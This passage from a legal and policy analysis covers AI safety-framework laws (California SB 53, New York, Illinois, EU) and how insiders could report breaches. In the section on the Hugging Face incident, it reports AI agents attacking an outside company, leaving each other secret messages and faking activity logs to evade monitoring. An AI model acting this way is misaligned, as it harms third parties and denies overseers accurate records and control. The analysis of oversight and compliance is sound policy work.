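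The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Four concern the models: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from test results, the review before a release or extensive internal use, and the use of outside assessors. Another three are the company's internal governance, its response to incidents, and its protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that someone would need to steal to copy a model. The framework must also cover the risks of the developer using its own models internally, such as a model getting around oversight, and explain how it incorporates recognised standards and how the developer will update it.

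The statute lets the company decide what its framework says. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis written days before the legislature passed the bill, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could probably cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit, and skipping the outside test would then not be a breach.

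A nuclear plant's self-written procedures must suit the circumstances, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for AI developers' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. The paper presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules.

The framework duty covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human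 oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of a framework matters because OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a compliance document alongside an older, broader safety policy. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and much of the older policies would fit that definition. California could argue that the companies must comply with those parts too. The companies could reply that the law requires one framework and that they have published it. The law has no rule for choosing between two documents that both fit, so an insider who believes a company broke a promise would be wise to check whether that promise appears in the compliance document.

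SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is easier to use than general deception law because the state does not have to connect the statement to consumers or investors. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the company in the example announced that outsiders had tested the model, the engineer's evidence could show both a breach of the framework and a false statement about following it.

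Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue above which a developer counts as large. The penalty section doesn't authorise the state to order a correction, but California's Unfair Competition Law allows courts to order companies to stop unlawful practices. The state is using that law in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

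At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Insiders are among the few people who could say whether their companies are complying.

### Who can report a breach and who can report a danger

SB 53 added a new protection to California's existing whistleblower law, and the two cover different people. The existing law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke a law and reports it to a government agency. A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks a law, so an engineer who reports that the developer skipped a test required by its framework is protected regardless of their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this as one of the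 statute's main achievements. Employees can also report incidents that the company should have disclosed and misleading safety statements.

An employee who reports a danger without alleging any breach has to meet a stricter test. SB 53 protects such a report only if it comes from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The requirement of a specific and substantial danger resembles the test in Teresa Chambers's case, but the traffic accidents she warned about would have caused far fewer than 50 deaths in a single incident.

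Nobody yet knows exactly which employees the term covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. An employee deciding whether to report a danger has to guess which reading a court will choose.

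Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports from developers, as a place to report a danger. Employees can still report a breach there, because the older law covers reports to any government agency. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to the press.

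Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee has accused. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law overall but credits it for this channel and for requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

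The state has far fewer obligations to the person who reports. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 does not require it to investigate, to decide whether a claim is true, or to reply. The office must refer calls to its general whistleblower hotline to the appropriate authority for "review and possible investigation", and officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

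The NRC, by contrast, must record a conclusion on each concern and send it to the worker. An AI engineer in California could receive monthly updates from the employer but hear nothing from the state. So although SB 53 gives the state a standard for judging a report, it does not create an insider allegation program.

The Attorney General can sue for a penalty if an engineer proves that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if a covered employee proves that a model is dangerous and the company has kept every promise, the Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. It also finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

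An employee who suffers retaliation has a stronger position in court. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues. But the Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, one hundredth of the maximum fine for breaching a framework.

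### The late amendments to SB 53

Critics argue that lawmakers removed much of the bill's protection in its last weeks. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly committee described a bill that protected both employees and contractors. According to the committee's later analysis, by September 2025 the sponsors had removed the protection for contractors, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

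The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, traced the narrowing of the whistleblower section to amendments made between September 2 and 5. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, told the newsroom that the change threatened transparency. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change as a balance. He said that developers worried about their trade secrets, and that if the law protected more people, more might use the protection unfairly.

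The criticism about contractors is strong. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models in search of weaknesses, and these people may be the first to find a serious one. If a contractor had discovered the skipped test, SB 53 would not have protected them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they count as employees, but few people would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report. SB 53 does not protect staff at independent evaluators either.

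Under the statute, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists but does not have to be right, and can report a broken framework promise before anyone has been hurt. The statute therefore does not support the Public Press's other claim, that employees have protection only after harm has occurred or if they accurately predict a catastrophe. The newsroom seems to have mistaken the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires injury or death, for a list of what employees may report. That definition determines which incidents a company must disclose and helps determine who is a covered employee.

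Even so, the amendments left some warnings of danger unprotected when the employee knows of no broken rule. In that case, SB 53 protects neither a safety team member who foresees 30 deaths nor a salesperson who foresees 1,000. Both could report a breach of the framework, but a developer that promises less gives its employees fewer breaches to report, and so has some control over how much protection they have.

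### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied most of California's approach, while the European Union combined a similar framework with duties that do not depend on what the developer writes.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | Whether compliance is a duty | Where an insider can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | Yes, since January 2026 | Attorney General, federal authorities or the company's internal channel; any government agency for a breach |
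| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody | Yes, from January 2027 | Public bodies, under the state's general whistleblower law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Nobody, but outside auditors check compliance | Yes, from January 2028 | Confidential channels, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers set the duties, independent experts wrote the code of practice, and the developer writes its framework | The European Commission and member states assessed the code; nobody approves individual frameworks | Yes for the Act; the code is optional | The EU's AI Office or national authorities |

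New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same ten topics as California's law and imposes the same duty to comply. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the codified New York text, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's Attorney General could use this difference to challenge a framework that contains little more than good intentions.

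The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general law already protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law covers contractors and applies even if only one person is in significant danger. A contractor in New York who foresees 30 deaths may therefore have better protection than a safety researcher in California, even though California's statute has a chapter on AI whistleblowers.

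New York is also creating an institution that could eventually run an insider program. The Act sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers pay for the office through an industry assessment. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so neither body has had a chance to show how it will treat an insider's report.

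Illinois went further on verification. An engrossed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material deviation from the law's requirements, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California had enacted no such audit requirement, according to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*.

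Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, so a competent audit should find the skipped outside test even if no employee speaks up. Insiders would still matter, because an auditor works largely from records the company supplies. An engineer could tell the state that managers had created a test record afterwards or left a model off the list. The audit does not determine whether the framework is good enough, so a company can pass by following a weak one.

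Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law's confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties they would help to enforce. During 2027, an employee in Illinois who reports that a developer broke a promise in its framework will have to rely on another state's law to call that a violation.

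The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

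An investigator in Brussels can therefore judge the skipped test against more than the company's own promise. The code sets its own conditions for outside evaluation, and the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk still applies if the company deletes the promise from its framework. That duty is broad enough that experts could disagree about whether a company has met it, but the company cannot change it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

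The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can report in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials without giving a name. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. It requires national authorities to follow up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. These duties are closer to the NRC's practice than anything in the three state laws, though the deadlines bind national authorities, while the AI Office supervises these models.

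Another problem is that most engineers at the leading developers work in the United States. They can send evidence to the AI Office in Brussels, which can use it, but an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce European employment protections there. California's general law might not help either, since it covers reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" and a court would have to decide whether a foreign agency qualifies.

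### When a developer rewrites its framework

A duty to follow one's own framework can weaken over time because the developer can change the framework. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission or have to give advance notice, even if the change makes the framework weaker. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

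A reactor operator would need the NRC's approval to weaken its quality assurance commitments, but an AI developer only has to explain publicly why it changed its framework. A false explanation could violate the ban on misleading statements, and an insider might have emails that show the real reason. But a developer that truthfully says it removed a safeguard because it was slowing work down has met the amendment rule's requirements.

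OpenAI weakened its framework before these laws took effect. Its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set risk levels for a model's ability to persuade people and did not allow the company to release a model that remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior and its usage policies. The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

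In March 2025, an employee reporting that OpenAI was about to release a model with a "high" persuasion score could have cited a specific limit in the company's framework. Two months later, the employee could not have done so, because OpenAI had revised the framework and removed the limit. SB 53 would not have prevented this if it had been in force. OpenAI published the revision and its reasons, as the law requires, and the framework would not have needed to cover persuasion at all, because persuasion is not among the three routes to catastrophe in the statute.

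Other companies may be doing the same. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly walking back their commitments, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

Developers need some freedom to revise their frameworks. AI changes faster than reactor design, and a company that could never drop a useless test would have good reason to promise as few tests as possible. But this freedom is a problem for an insider program, because a company follows the same procedure whether it is making a sensible correction or weakening a commitment for convenience, and no official has to decide which it is doing.

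SB 53 has no clause on which version of a revised framework an investigator should use. The natural reading is that a developer must comply with the framework in force when it acts. On that reading, a company that skipped a promised outside test on March 5 and dropped the promise on March 10 still broke it, and an employee could report the breach in May. The NRC treats nuclear plants the same way.

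The 30-day period for publication creates a harder case. Suppose the company drops the promise internally on March 10, puts the untested model into extensive use on March 20, and publishes the new framework on April 5. On March 20, the framework on its website still included the promise to test. The engineer would reasonably report a breach, and the company would reply that it had followed the framework as amended.

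California would probably have the better argument. The statute requires a company to publish and comply with the same document, and a company that leaves an abandoned promise on its website may be misleading the public. But the legislature gave developers 30 days to publish a change, and a court might decide that it meant to let them act on the change before publishing it. An investigator would therefore need to know when the company decided on the change as well as when it published it. The public can see only the publication date, so an employee with the minutes of the March 10 meeting could settle whether the company changed its framework before using the model or falsely claimed afterwards that it had.

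### The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting threshold

The incident reporting rules in these laws may not cover events as serious as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

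SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must take place outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but noted that public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their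 actions. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape, so that condition was arguably met too. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy.

The case for reporting has grown stronger since the August hearing. In an investigation published at the end of that month, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks a lot like deception to get around monitoring. One could still dispute that it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, because every more capable model arguably increases the risk a little. Snow's statement was also one official's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

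The definition of a reportable incident is poorly suited to its purpose because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, officials may need a report to find out whether agents deceived anyone, but the developer has to file one only if they did. Even a mandatory report can contain little detail. SB 53's reporting form calls for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

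European rules come closer to covering the attack. Companies that sign the EU code of practice commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning of them. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers an internal test, though one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released.

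The threshold limits what a company must tell the state more than what an employee may tell it. Before Snow spoke, outside experts had separately questioned whether OpenAI's models had crossed a limit in the company's own framework. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project said that, on a plain reading, the models seemed to have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. He noted that they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached that threshold.

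If Johnson is right, OpenAI's framework required stricter safeguards during development, whether or not the attack was a reportable incident. An employee who knew that the company had recognised the capability but continued without those safeguards could report a breach to the Attorney General. The employee would need to show that the promise was part of a framework covered by SB 53 and that the models had crossed the threshold. The second point could depend on the framework's wording, as it did in the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

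## When vague wording prevents a finding of noncompliance

A law like SB 53 can require an AI developer to follow its safety framework, but requiring compliance doesn't make vague wording more specific. If a framework never commits the company to anything definite, an engineer can report everything that happened and still not show a breach. This problem is the other half of the fourth premise in the argument against insider programs.

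### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

Critics use "vague" for several different faults, and an insider's evidence helps with some of them more than others.

A clause is strictly vague when it has no clear boundary. One route to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity involves unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems, but it is unclear whether five systems would count as "many". The founder of the Midas Project thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the threshold, but conceded to Fortune that the wording left room for dispute. The flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough, for instance if the clause requires attacks that give deep control over a computer's operating system.

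Vague wording can still clearly apply to some cases. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the Midas Project's findings. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap comes from the extra reasoning time, but few people would call the increase immaterial.

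Google mainly disputed the facts. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. An engineer who knew which model was running and when Google tested it could settle this dispute without anyone defining "material".

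A clause is ambiguous when it has two distinct readings, each of which may be precise. The developer xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The 50% limit was exact, but xAI and its critics disagreed about which models it covered.

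A clause gives the company discretion when it lets the company decide whether or how to act. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and EU rules, OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts and implements "appropriate" safety mitigations. An engineer could prove that OpenAI consulted no outside experts before a release and still not show noncompliance, because "may" doesn't require OpenAI to consult any.

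This is the hardest fault for an insider to overcome, but OpenAI's discretion has limits. The same framework commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the engineer can show that nobody wrote such a justification, OpenAI has missed a required step, however much freedom it had to decide whether the risks were acceptable. Emails would also matter if they showed that the people who signed the justification did not believe it, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

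### What a clause needs before anyone can show a breach

The nuclear plant had to inspect a rubber joint every 18 months, a promise that is easy to check. The inspection is a required act, and the 18-month interval provides both an observable trigger and a deadline. The plant can name the person responsible, and its work records show what that person did. If the plant and the technician disagree about what counts as an inspection, the NRC can take a position without the plant's agreement.

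Some of the six elements are more necessary than others. Without both a trigger and a required act, there is nothing to breach. An event such as a product launch can replace a calendar deadline. Naming a person mainly helps the investigator know whom to question, and a record makes the case easier to prove. An outside interpreter prevents the company from winning every argument by later choosing whichever reading suits it.

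The table applies these tests to clauses from three developers' frameworks, based on each clause's own wording. The Anthropic clauses come from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and the accompanying roadmap. Google's promise about governments comes from its 2025 framework. In the last column, "uncertain" means that California might be able to enforce the clause under SB 53, but no court has decided whether it can.

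| Clause, in summary | Observable trigger | Required act | Deadline | Responsible person | Record | Outside interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: halt development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Partly | Yes | Implied | No | No | Uncertain |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at High cyber capability | Partly | Partly | Implied | No | No | Uncertain |
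| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Partly | Yes | Yes | Legal department | Yes | A court |
| Anthropic, scaling policy: publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Anthropic, roadmap: pursue public safety goals | No | No | Varies | No | Yes | No |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework: evaluate an update that materially improves performance | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Uncertain |
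| Google, Frontier Safety Framework: "aim" to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk | Partly | No | No | No | No | Uncertain |

Violations are easiest to prove for clauses about publishing documents. For example, an employee could easily prove that OpenAI took 45 days to publish a change to its framework. It would be much harder, and much more important, to prove that OpenAI developed a model past the Critical threshold.

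Some security clauses are more definite. OpenAI's governance framework states that the company's model weights are encrypted in storage and in transit, and that its models run in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted "by default". An engineer with access to the settings could check both statements. OpenAI could cite the words "by default" to explain an exception, but not a general practice of leaving connections open.

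Other parts of a framework can supply details missing from a vague clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns final decisions to the chief executive or a designee, and commits the company to recording the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders that reviews each model. But everyone with authority to interpret the framework works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

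Exact clauses can also cause problems, because a precise consequence can make a loosely worded trigger less reliable. If crossing a threshold would halt a company's most valuable project, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that its if-then commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

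### Scoring frameworks and reviewing compliance

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

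Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. These were two of the most common gaps. Without those limits, an employee who thinks a project has become too dangerous cannot point to a stated boundary that the company has crossed.

The scores measure how well a framework manages risk, though, and a weak framework can be easy to enforce. A company that promised only to publish a test result every March would score badly, but anyone could check in April whether it had kept that promise. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a similar limitation. In July 2025 it graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, and gave none a grade above C+, but an investigator could not tell from a poor grade whether a company had broken a particular promise.

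To find noncompliance, somebody has to compare a company's promises with its conduct. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer do this. They discuss who could conduct a review, what information the reviewer could use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, and how the findings could influence development and release. For each question, they set out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn of costs, damage to a company's reputation and leaks of sensitive information.

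A reviewer could help resolve ambiguity by asking the company to choose a reading before the next release. Discretion would remain a problem, since the reviewer could only confirm that the company had made a decision it was free to make. Such reviews are still uncommon. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of compliance remained limited.

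### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). High is the level below Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one of them, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

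The rating made one clause of the Preparedness Framework relevant. The framework sets out its requirements in a table with columns for capabilities, their associated risks and safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

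The risk column of the same row adds a condition. It describes how a model that could get around isolation and monitoring might undermine OpenAI's control over other risks, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI uses that term for a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a cyberattack.

The Midas Project charged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the charge on February 10, along with OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards as well, and considered them unnecessary because it did not believe the model had long-range autonomy.

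OpenAI had already noted in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. The Midas Project objected that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

#### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading makes practical sense. The safeguards are supposed to address the risk described beside them, and the framework calls them "risk-specific". A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage, however good it is at hacking.

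The wording of the safeguards column favours the Midas Project. The column already sets its own conditions, applying protections against misuse to external deployment and protections against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. It could have listed long-range autonomy as a further condition but does not.

An appendix to the framework strengthens the case against OpenAI's interpretation. It lists claims a company could establish to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. One is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. This implies that OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy, but on OpenAI's reading the requirement would not apply to such a model. The appendix is only illustrative, so it does not settle the matter.

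The framework's entry for long-range autonomy could also support either side. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. That could mean that High capability alone is enough to require the report, or that the entry applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, but qualifies this with "probably". The Midas Project's reading seems better, but the wording was probably ambiguous.

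#### What would follow from each reading

If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI's own report nearly establishes a breach. The company had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but the monitors checked the model's actions after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. It could still argue that its internal use was not "large-scale", or that other protections were sufficient.

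If OpenAI is right, the dispute depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for that and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The published evidence is mixed. The system card describes the model's performance in the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

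OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule out dangerous cybersecurity capability. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, even though it also lacked a reliable way to rule out dangerous capability there. The framework does not explicitly require equal caution in both cases, so this inconsistency is not itself a breach.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, no authority had announced a finding on the charge. California's November lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack.

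#### The same clause after July

OpenAI made the next dispute easier to judge by publishing its interpretation. From February on, anyone could hold the company to the narrower rule that a model needs the safeguards if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

In July, OpenAI began describing models that seemed to have both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for about two and a half days, and OpenAI was already treating one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now.

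OpenAI could no longer rely on the ambiguity it had identified in February. An investigator would have to ask which safeguards were in place and whether they met OpenAI's High standard. The framework lets the company judge whether they did, so the finding would depend on its discretion.

OpenAI began rewriting its rules in response to the events of the summer. In August it was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework's loose wording had not prevented the company from acting on it.

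The governance framework that OpenAI designated for SB 53 in May omits the disputed clause. Its "Tier 2" describes High cybersecurity capability in nearly the same words, but the framework does not say that reaching this tier requires misalignment safeguards. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". An employee who made the February complaint today would first have to persuade California that SB 53 also covers the older framework.

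The Midas Project's September charge depended less on interpretation. It alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including, according to Forlini, assessments of loss of control. The governance framework commits OpenAI to publishing details of its assessments when it launches a model. It is unclear how much detail is enough, but anyone can check whether OpenAI has published an assessment at all.

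### What an insider could have added

Suppose an OpenAI employee had gone to the Attorney General in February 2026 with internal records about GPT-5.3-Codex. The records in this table are hypothetical, and nobody has reported that they exist.

| Internal record | Would it settle the wording? | Would it settle the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the clause from early 2025, with comments | Partly, by showing what the writers intended | No |
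| A launch checklist from late 2025 that lists misalignment safeguards as required | Partly, by showing how staff understood the clause | No |
| Messages showing when staff first noticed the ambiguity | No | Only the timing |
| Usage logs for the model inside OpenAI | No | Yes, on the scale of internal use |
| Results of the substitute tests and the advisory group's minutes | No | Partly, because no agreed threshold for autonomy existed |
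| The internal safeguards report | No | Yes, on which safeguards OpenAI had assessed |

The launch checklist would probably be the most damaging evidence. If it showed that OpenAI's staff had planned for the safeguards until the safeguards threatened to delay the release, the company's claim that it had always meant something narrower would be hard to believe. The state could then pursue the company for making a false statement about compliance, even if the clause remained ambiguous.

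If drafts showed that the writers had always meant to require long-range autonomy as well, OpenAI's statement about its intentions would be true. But the public and the state had only the published text, so a court would still have to decide whether a company must comply with what it meant or with what a reasonable reader would understand.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they are also reluctant to penalise someone for violating a rule that did not give fair warning, which would favour OpenAI. The fair-warning principle applies less naturally when the company facing the penalty wrote the rule. No court has yet applied either principle to a safety framework under SB 53.

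Someone would have to choose an interpretation of the wording before the logs and test results would matter. The usage logs and safeguards report could be enough to substantiate a breach under the Midas Project's interpretation. Under OpenAI's, experts might still disagree about autonomy even with the complete test results, because the company had not decided in advance what score would count.

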